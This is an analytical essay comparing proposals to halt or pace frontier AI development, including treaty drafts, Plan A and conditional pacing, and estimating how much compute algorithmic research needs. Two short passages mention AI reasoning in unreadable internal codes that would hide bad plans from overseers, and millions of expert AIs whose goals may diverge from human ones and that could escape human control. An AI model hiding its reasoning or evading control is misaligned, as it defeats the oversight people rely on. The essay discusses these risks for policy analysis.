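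Scher and colleagues meant their treaty to take effect, and to stop AI from advancing, before any system can automate AI research. They accept that once a system can do a substantial part of AI development, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. In November 2025 they thought their proposal would work if governments adopted it at once, and warned that delay could undermine it. A year later Anthropic announced that it expects AI to double the pace of progress. If governments wait until AI can automate research, a halt would therefore need to limit research and the use of existing models from its first day. Governments could avoid some of those limits by halting earlier, but they would have to act on forecasts, with less evidence to persuade the public or one another.

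## The case for slowing and steering research rather than stopping it

The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit on training runs is not enough by itself, but it doesn't want research or training to stop for long. Its plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China make a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

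In the scenario, both countries halt large-scale AI research and training for about six months in 2029, while existing models continue to serve customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, companies then resume training in data centres that both governments can inspect, under a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the most brilliant people, and set those AIs to work on alignment.

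### Why a halt might not last

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's message is that people can slow superintelligence but can't stave it off. This slightly overstates its members' view. One of them wrote in the discussion of *AI 2040* that a long shutdown, which they call Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". Their worry is what happens when the shutdown ends.

Alexander points out that treaties rarely last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal collapses after fifty years and nobody has used the time well, the race resumes from where it stopped. Someone may also cheat while the deal is in force. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other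 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms would also make inspection harder each year, Scher and colleagues warn.

Alexander adds that the longer people spend on alignment, the smaller the danger from AI becomes, but the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic builds up. He thinks further delay will start to do more harm than good after decades rather than centuries.

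If solving alignment takes as long as Scher and colleagues fear, these points count against relying on a halt for that long, but not against a five-year halt.

One critic in the discussion accepted that a deal might collapse but concluded that governments should make restarting slow. The critic thinks that if they destroyed many of the chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, the race would need 10 to 20 years to recover, enough time to agree on another deal. A member of the project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, though a hidden cluster would then matter more. They differ mainly about what a long wait would bring. The critic hopes that by 2126 the great powers could be as friendly as France and Germany are now. In the project's view, even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

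### Chips can be destroyed and ideas cannot

The more unusual part of Plan A concerns the kind of progress to allow once training resumes. The plan's deterrent is that governments can destroy chips if the deal collapses, but nobody can take back a better algorithm once researchers publish it, and every covert project will have it too.

One of the plan's authors illustrates how much this could matter with a scenario set at the start of 2029. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, around half of them used for AI research and development, and a covert project has about 500,000. Legal research therefore has about 200 times as many chips as the covert project. Suppose effective compute at the legal frontier then grows a hundredfold. The table counts the covert project's starting position as 1, assumes that every new algorithm leaks to it, and ignores anything it discovers itself.

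| Source of the hundredfold gain | Legal frontier | Covert project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| More chips only | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Ten times the chips, algorithms ten times better | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Better algorithms only | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |

Legal models are equally strong in the last three rows, but in the last row a covert project's effective compute also grows a hundredfold. This is why the plan aims for most progress to come from larger training runs.

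Some proponents of slowing and steering research don't expect to stop algorithmic progress completely, and think that solving alignment would probably produce some as a side effect. They would rather steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software built around particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale. New network designs and better training formulas spread far more easily.

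Plan A's weakness is that it leaves the world with many more chips. If somebody finds a much more efficient algorithm in 2035, it can run on far more hardware than under Habryka's Plan A*, which tightly limits chips. Plan A therefore depends heavily on algorithmic progress actually slowing, and its tools for slowing it are direct regulation and publicity.

### Research that nobody can keep to themselves

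In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo lists "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Nearly all code, experiments and methods from frontier AI research would become public at once. Model weights and some data would stay locked inside the research data centres, where outsiders could buy computing time to run their own experiments on the latest models.

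The publicity is partly meant to discourage research. A company pays to search for better algorithms because it hopes to be ahead of its rivals for a while. If rivals get each discovery immediately, the company bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit, so it has less reason to search. A commenter pointed out that this turns research into a public good, which markets usually undersupply. One of the authors agreed and called this "a feature, not a bug".

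The project's example is AI that reasons in internal codes that people can't read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, because it helps them notice when a model is planning something bad. But each company has a motive to work on unreadable reasoning in case a competitor develops it first. If all research were public, each company could see that nobody else was working on it, and would know that its own success would bring no lasting advantage.

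The obvious drawback is that published algorithms help the covert projects the plan is meant to hold back. The project's very rough estimate is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors could see everything and the public saw only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to live inside sealed sites. If those shares apply on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold improvement at the legal frontier would give a covert project gains of roughly 22-fold, 9-fold and 2-fold. The authors accept the higher leakage because they think governments are more likely to regulate badly than to be overtaken by a hidden cluster, and because they doubt that anyone could keep algorithms secret for long.

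Ajeya Cotra supports the idea for a different reason. She works at METR, and in Planned Obsolescence she describes gathering information from AI companies for METR's report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking questions such as "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a few people at METR could see all the answers. When more people could discuss them, they raised many points the first group had missed.

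Cotra thinks that with total transparency, scientists could work out together which practices are dangerous, and checking whether a company follows the rules would be almost trivial. She thinks governments probably won't require it, because they would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside auditors, which is METR's own line of work, and warns that it would make AI systems harder to trust.

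Cotra's argument holds even if publicity doesn't slow research, and the claim that it does is weaker. One commenter on *AI 2040* observes that most advances in AI came from people who gave their ideas away, including the Google researchers who published the transformer. Publication can also attract talent. Another commenter, whose podcast interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, reports that the interviewer suggested publishing everything would recreate academic life inside rich companies, as DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to do to recruit people. By this account, Dean found the point compelling and agreed that regulation would have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress.

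That concession seems right for human researchers, who care about reputation. It may matter less once research is largely automated, because a company doesn't need to recruit copies of a model. How much the copies discover depends mostly on how many chips the company gives them, and a company with nothing to gain from a discovery would rather sell that computing power to customers.

But another commenter thinks the authors neglect the advantage of being first, since a rival needs time to understand a published method and train a model with it. A company could also look for ideas that work only with its own data or hardware. The authors might welcome some of this research, because such ideas don't help covert projects much, but it would keep companies racing.

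In a longer criticism in the same discussion, one critic imagines how regulators would cope. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, and that the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but companies in Europe and America copy the method before the talks get anywhere. The critic doubts that governments could more than halve the speed of progress in this way, and trusts them much more to control physical objects such as chips. The example is invented, but the difficulty is real, because publishing code and papers doesn't oblige anyone to explain which part of them made the model better.

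Openness also conflicts with security. One commenter fears that researchers could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Another notes that AI policy usually tries to keep attackers out of the laboratories, whereas Plan A would make public most of what they want to steal. If the policy proved a mistake, nobody could withdraw what companies had published, an objection that uses the plan's own argument about algorithms.

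Some critics prefer secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for sharing what they know. According to a reply in the discussion, this might not make a deal safer, because inspectors from each country would still have to work in the other's laboratories. Both governments would therefore learn of any very efficient algorithm, and they are the two actors best able to run it in secret.

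*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published about a week after the July statement, narrows its authors' earlier recommendation for the case where the United States acts alone. It calls total transparency less desirable outside an international deal and would require publication only of safety research. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, or about a year if American companies halted and China could no longer learn from their newest work. A country with such a short lead would probably not publish its best methods without getting something in return. For domestic use, the paper relies more on inference floors, which reserve a minimum share of computing power for outside customers, and on rules that keep the newest models out of AI research.

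### Limits only on the most dangerous research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to restrict much less. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responds to the July statement by proposing a conditional form of "pacing". The government would work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. It would encourage companies to move people and chips to other work only if they crossed a threshold. Companies could use the freed resources to serve customers, make models safer, improve defences against attacks, or build applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

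Under this kind of pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today, because the Institute for Progress wants to prevent a leap like Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day. It also fears that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop people from using AI to solve other problems.

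The case for waiting rested partly on mixed evidence. In August Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models had begun a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration. In November Anthropic announced that it expects the pace to double, which makes the condition look closer to being met. But the think tank hasn't said what would meet it, whether a threshold should depend on the speed of research or on the capabilities that researchers are pursuing, or how long governments have to decide. Several of its 23 recommendations would help to answer these questions, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify.

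A reader of Fist and Khan's shorter version on the blog Noahpinion questioned how the United States could extend its lead in AI, another of their recommendations, while moving effort away from the frontier. Export controls and better protection against theft are part of the answer, because they hold others back. But Fist and Khan also recommend more electricity and easier construction of data centres, which would also provide computing power for the research that the government might later want to limit.

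This proposal could cover the experiments and agents that a training halt leaves legal, but training runs would keep growing.

### The price of an agreement that lasts

These proposals differ from those in the previous two sections in what they let continue.

| Proposal | Chips | Search for better algorithms | Strongest legal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's Plan A* | Heavy limits on supply | Continues, slowed by the shortage of chips | Improve slowly |
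| Scher and colleagues | Monitored, with a ban on large training runs | Banned if it would make general AI more capable | Meant to stop improving |
| Plan A, after the first halt | Keep growing | Slowed by regulation and publicity | Improve under a rising ceiling |
| Institute for Progress | Keep growing | Limited only above risk thresholds | May improve faster than today |

Supporters of Plan A accept continued progress because they think it makes an agreement easier to keep. Companies can keep selling better products, voters get cures and income, and the two governments have less to gain from cheating. Continued progress also gives safety researchers stronger models to study and use as assistants. They think these benefits outweigh a few extra years with weaker models, provided the stronger models stay under control.

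That condition is hard to meet. Under the plan, by the mid-2030s there would be millions or billions of AIs at the level of top human experts, and they might not share human goals. To keep them safe, the plan relies on guarded data centres and constant monitoring, with AIs from different companies and countries watching one another. One reader doubted that people would still be in charge after years of this. Someone defending the plan replied that if such controls work only for weaker AIs, the countries would have to halt at whatever lower level the controls can handle.

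The mid-2030s stop would itself be a halt on frontier training, and the AIs still running would be far better researchers than any that exist today. If Plan A's limits on algorithmic research failed at that point, those AIs could make in months the discoveries that the limits had been meant to prevent for years.

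## How much computing power algorithmic research needs

Algorithmic research uses chips, whether people or copies of a model do it. If finding a better algorithm takes a cluster nearly as large as the one that trains a frontier model, a training halt would stop much of the research too. If it takes only a few chips, the halt would barely slow the research, and inspectors would struggle to detect it.

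### What 36 published ideas cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computing power algorithmic research needs. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write its treaty draft. He started from DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which were among the best open models when they were released and whose developers had explained in detail how they trained them. He then listed the pretraining innovations used in these models and their direct predecessors, regardless of how often other researchers cite them. The list has 36 innovations, from the transformer to ways of spreading one model across many chips.

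For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could find it. The experiments in the transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under various limits on computing power. A budget equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (on the order of 10²¹ FLOP), would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

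These are small amounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak low-precision speed, perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 in 2025, would take a day and a half to reach 10²¹ FLOP and less than an hour and a half to repeat the transformer experiments. All 36 innovations together total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 alone.

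A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic to develop. They do the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody has to train a model to check that they work. Some of them did need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one method of splitting up training took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A limit on hardware would restrict this kind of work, but a limit on FLOP would not.

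These figures may be too low. Barnett could count only what researchers published, so he missed failed ideas, most of the later tests in larger models, and unpublished work at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He also left out post-training.

A training halt may block even less than his figures suggest. His FLOP limit covers everything a researcher or company does over some period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. A training halt limits each run separately, and a paper's total usually comes from many runs. Researchers with too little computing power could also run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Even a monthly limit would delay some studies rather than block them. At 10²¹ FLOP a month, a study that needs 10²² FLOP would take ten months, though one that needs 10²³ would take more than eight years.

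The computation used to develop a new algorithmic innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that needed almost none. In Barnett's catalogue, only one of the ten innovations from before 2020 took more than 10²² FLOP, but seven of the eight from 2024 did. If the trend continues, the typical figure will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. It's hard to tell whether finding good ideas now takes more computation or researchers are just using the chips they have. A fixed limit on computation would slow research more every year in the first case, but in the second it would mostly lead researchers to use computation more sparingly.

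### Ideas that get better with size

Most of the evidence on the other side is about compute-dependent innovations. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known innovations into those that help at every model size and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They then tried several of them in small copies of GPT-2. Three that help at every size together cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and gave roughly no net gain in larger ones. The researchers estimated from results published in 2017 that the transformer had cut computation by a factor of 20 to 50.

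Henry Josephson, a member of the team, argued in a guest post for Epoch AI that compute-dependent ideas accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain in efficiency, and that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. The team's experiments only modestly support this. Their largest test model had about 165 million weights, and no compute-dependent idea showed a clear advantage in it. The large gains in Josephson's argument come from other people's papers.

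Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of model size directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research behind MIT FutureTech's claim that most gains in pretraining came from compute-dependent innovations. They compared the transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size, all tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017.

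To reach a mediocre loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Both designs closely followed the same kind of formula:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−k)

Here C is the training computation and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constant a differs between the two designs. The exponent k, which measures how fast a design improves with computation, is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an LSTM uses C FLOP, a transformer can match it with C/f FLOP, where f is the transformer's advantage and grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

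Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training text, cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted adds a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two compute-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88% of the gain.

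Epoch AI notes that the data stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below, and calls an extrapolation to 10²³ heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, around a central estimate of 3,360-fold. Compute-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so that finding is much more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

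They did not run experiments on training data, which may account for much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every pairing of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If most progress comes from data, a lot of research could need little computing power, because a researcher can filter a dataset differently, train a small model on it and test the result. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do much of this by trial and error.

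Small tests can mislead about data too. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, and that a very large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also measured performance with fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Barnett measured something closer to what frontier developers care about, as did Gundlach and colleagues, but none of them had access to a frontier developer's experiments.

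### Finding an idea and proving it

The transformer is the most compute-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but it is also among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute to develop. This is possible because an idea that works best in large models may already show an advantage in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a level of performance that takes only 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about one second of computation on an H100.

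At around 10²⁰ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and training data does about as well as the rule it replaced, which came from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The older rule was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models, and the study that corrected it took about 10²³ FLOP. Under a strict limit on computing power, researchers would probably still have found the transformer, but they might have kept using the older rule.

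Researchers sometimes have an idea long before they know how useful it is. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, appeared in 2019. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its benefit was not obvious because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

Before putting a new idea into a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, frontier developers test it at several increasing sizes and fit a curve to the results to judge whether the trend will hold at full size. The trend often doesn't hold, and Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said in a remark quoted by Epoch AI that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An online commenter with no inside knowledge guessed that developers usually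 prove a new method within a factor of about 100 of the final run's size. No developer has published a figure, so this guess is useful mainly for rough calculations.

Finding an idea can take much less computation than proving it works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company tries 1,000 ideas at 10²⁰ FLOP each, repeats the best 100 at 10²² FLOP each, and repeats the best ten of those at 10²⁴ FLOP each. The three rounds use 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The last round tests only 1% of the original ideas but takes 90% of the computation. A research paper can stop well before that round, and Barnett's totals mostly come from the paper that first introduced each idea, so they probably cover only the smaller amount of computation used to find it.

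Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), also thought that computing power matters a lot. Interviewers asked them to imagine a company where 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, did all the work. Research labour would increase 900-fold, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Most of them said that the time experiments take to run would become the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times faster.

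They expected small experiments to benefit most, because these are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. But one researcher doubted that many small tests could replace a few large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Someone who could test only on the smaller models might have dropped the idea.

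These interviews are from March 2024, before AI agents did much research, and Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts. The interviewees were told to assume that the stock of chips kept growing, so their answers don't describe a halt in which it is frozen. How much more research extra labour can get out of a fixed stock is a separate dispute.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the best argument that proof can take less compute. He argued that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer projects were training at frontier scale. In his guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson called this a fair point, but replied that "small" now means something much larger at a leading company. Its small experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show how a compute-dependent idea is trending.

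Josephson's reply seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s produce 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. The study that used the most compute in Barnett's catalogue, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, would take them about six weeks. That much compute is out of reach for most universities but still hundreds of times less than a frontier run uses.

### Limits at 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP

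*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four set a size above which training would be illegal. The treaty draft has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others would allow runs of up to 10²⁷. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵ for their Compute Pause Button.

The table combines Barnett's catalogue with the guess that developers need to test a method with computing power within a factor of 100 of the final run's. The last column uses the chip speed from the treaty draft.

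| Limit on a single run | Innovations whose experiments used more than this in total | Largest final run that a legal test could support | Time for 1,000 H100s to run the largest legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 12 of 36 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 years |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly affect research. Researchers could try new methods at any size up to today's frontier, and by the same rough guess they could show that methods would work in runs a hundred times larger.

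With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, researchers could still find almost everything they find now, and prove it well enough to use in a 10²⁶ FLOP run if such a run became legal again. The number of chips they had would matter more than the limit. A company with 100,000 H100s for research could run 100 tests of that size at once, each taking 12 days, or about 3,000 in a year. A team with eight H100s would need four years for one. Big companies would keep a large advantage in proving ideas and a much smaller one in finding them.

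A limit of 10²² FLOP would interfere with research much more, mainly by preventing researchers from confirming that their ideas work. In the invented example, the company would lose its last round of tests, leaving it with ten promising ideas and no good way to tell which work in a frontier model. It could make progress on small models, but it might spend years improving methods that fail when scaled up.

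For new methods, the treaty draft comes close to this. It allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if American and Chinese inspectors approve them and they use only techniques on an official list. A researcher could therefore test a new training method without permission only below 10²² FLOP. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, which could do a test of that size in a week.

Post-training is an exception to most of this. Testing a new kind of reinforcement learning requires a large model, but a halt leaves the existing large models in place. The experiments have usually needed much less computation than pretraining, though companies have been spending more on reinforcement learning. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did. The treaty draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

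Compute-dependence also affects how long a limit stays useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the threefold yearly gain assumed by Scher and colleagues overstates the gain under a fixed limit, because part of the measured gain came from using the same ideas in larger runs. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the path developers actually took, but would have doubled only about every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year) with runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han measured about 1.6-fold a year in their own small runs.

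At those rates, models trained under a limit a hundred times below the frontier would take seven to ten years to match today's best, compared with about four years at the threefold rate. This correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is doubtful because both estimates come from models at least 100,000 times smaller than a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and neither includes post-training, which has brought much of the recent progress.

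The same argument is a problem for plans that let training runs grow while holding back algorithms, as Plan A does. Forethought points out that compute-dependent ideas become easier to notice as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, and somebody would soon stumble on it. Larger runs may also make new ideas useful that don't help at today's sizes. Plan A can tolerate some of this, because its supporters would rather companies found ideas that work only at scale than other kinds.

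## Whether AI researchers can make up for fixed computing power

Suppose governments halt large training runs and freeze the number of chips, and a company then sets a million copies of its best model to work on algorithms. The copies can plan experiments more carefully, code them faster and end failing ones early, but they all share the chips the company already had. How much this speeds up research depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

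### Thinking in place of testing

Economists have a standard formula for output that needs two inputs. Applied to AI research, it is

R = (αL^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, which sets how fast algorithms improve. L is labour, from people and AI systems together, and C is experiment compute (not the training computation that C stood for earlier). If today's amounts of L and C both count as 1, R also starts at 1. The weight α measures how much labour matters today. At α = 0.5, 1% more labour gives about 0.5% more research, and so does 1% more compute. The last letter, ρ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other, though economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead:

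σ = 1/(1−ρ)

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips (σ) is 0, extra labour is useless without extra chips, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. If σ is above 1, enough labour could do the research with no chips at all.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and with α = 0.5 and C fixed at 1, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5). This is like research in which each result takes six months of thinking and then six months of testing. More labour shortens the thinking, but the testing still takes six months, so even unlimited labour only doubles the speed.

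At σ of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2. Unlimited labour again removes the first term and leaves 0.5, but the exponent is now −5, which gives 32. Thinking can replace a lot of testing, but not all of it. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is (1−α)^(1/ρ) × C. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
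| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The table's rows differ enormously at the right but not much at the left, which matters more for a halt. In the earlier invented example, effective compute grew twelvefold a year, with algorithms supplying a factor of three. If training computation were frozen, algorithms would have to supply the whole twelvefold, so research would have to go about 2.3 times as fast. That takes about five times the labour if σ is 1, six times if it is 0.83 and eight times if it is 0.71. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. These figures apply when the halt begins, and labour would have to keep growing afterwards because ideas get harder to find.

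Doubling the number of chips also doubles the ceiling, and a training halt alone lets that number grow. If governments instead removed 90% of the chips used for experiments, progress with unlimited labour could reach at most a fifth of today's speed at σ = 0.5, or about three times today's speed at σ = 0.83.

The choice of α = 0.5 is mostly a convenience, and the ceilings are very sensitive to it. They would be 10 and 100,000 instead of 2 and 32 at α = 0.9, where labour is the main constraint, and 1.1 and 1.7 at α = 0.1. Experiment compute has grown much faster than research staff, which should have made labour the scarcer input if the two are hard to substitute for each other. But researchers also complain about waiting for chips, so it's hard to be confident about which input is scarcer.

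### When faster research speeds itself up

So far L has been a chosen number, but in practice it depends on the research itself, because better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model. More copies do more research, which improves the software again. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop would speed up or die out with the number of chips fixed.

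Whether AI researchers can make up for fixed computing power depends on r, the number of times the software level doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, r is λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles the software level.

If r is 1, each doubling of the software level takes as much research as had been done in total before it, which is twice what the previous doubling took. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes just as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs only about 41% more cumulative research. After a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months if r is 2, and 24 and 48 months if r is 0.5.

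Analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson use OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run a model at a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compare gains of this kind with growth in the number of researchers, and get values of r from 1 to 4 across several fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2 from computer vision data, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers have found values of about 1.9 for language models and 0.83 for chess programs.

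Most of these ranges include values below 1, and they may also be too high for a halt, because experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers and some of the gains credited to researchers came from chips. If σ is 1 and chips are frozen, the condition becomes α × r > 1, so at α = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives chips a weight of two-thirds, which cuts the estimated returns about threefold, to below 1.

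If σ is below 1, the ceiling on R eventually stops the acceleration whatever r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the only exception is if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Progress could still speed up for a while before R nears its ceiling.

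Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI thinks r is incomplete because it treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits progress into efficiency (how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already handle) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can handle at all). Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour from the same chips is spread over more tasks.

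Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling an explosion needs. His estimate for capability exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin. He bases it on METR's time horizons, calculating that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both thresholds were met in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not a probability. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

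If a halt stopped developers from training any more capable model, Tadepalli's reasoning suggests that it would also prevent an explosion, however little computing power the old model needed, unless that model could already do all the research. A limit at today's frontier would be much weaker, since developers could keep training better models within it. But Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the ones that run their experiments, so the 49% does not reflect the bottleneck that makes people doubt an explosion.

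### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies behave. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more chips per employee the more easily it can substitute chips for staff. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first version of the model measures research compute in FLOP, as the formula above does, and gives σ = 2.58, which means that researchers' thinking can very easily replace experiments. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so it replaces C with the number of such experiments a company can run. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative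 σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because, relative to salaries, a FLOP became far cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. As FLOPs got cheaper, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on chips, as they would if chips were replacing people. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. If those experiments are what matter, companies were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

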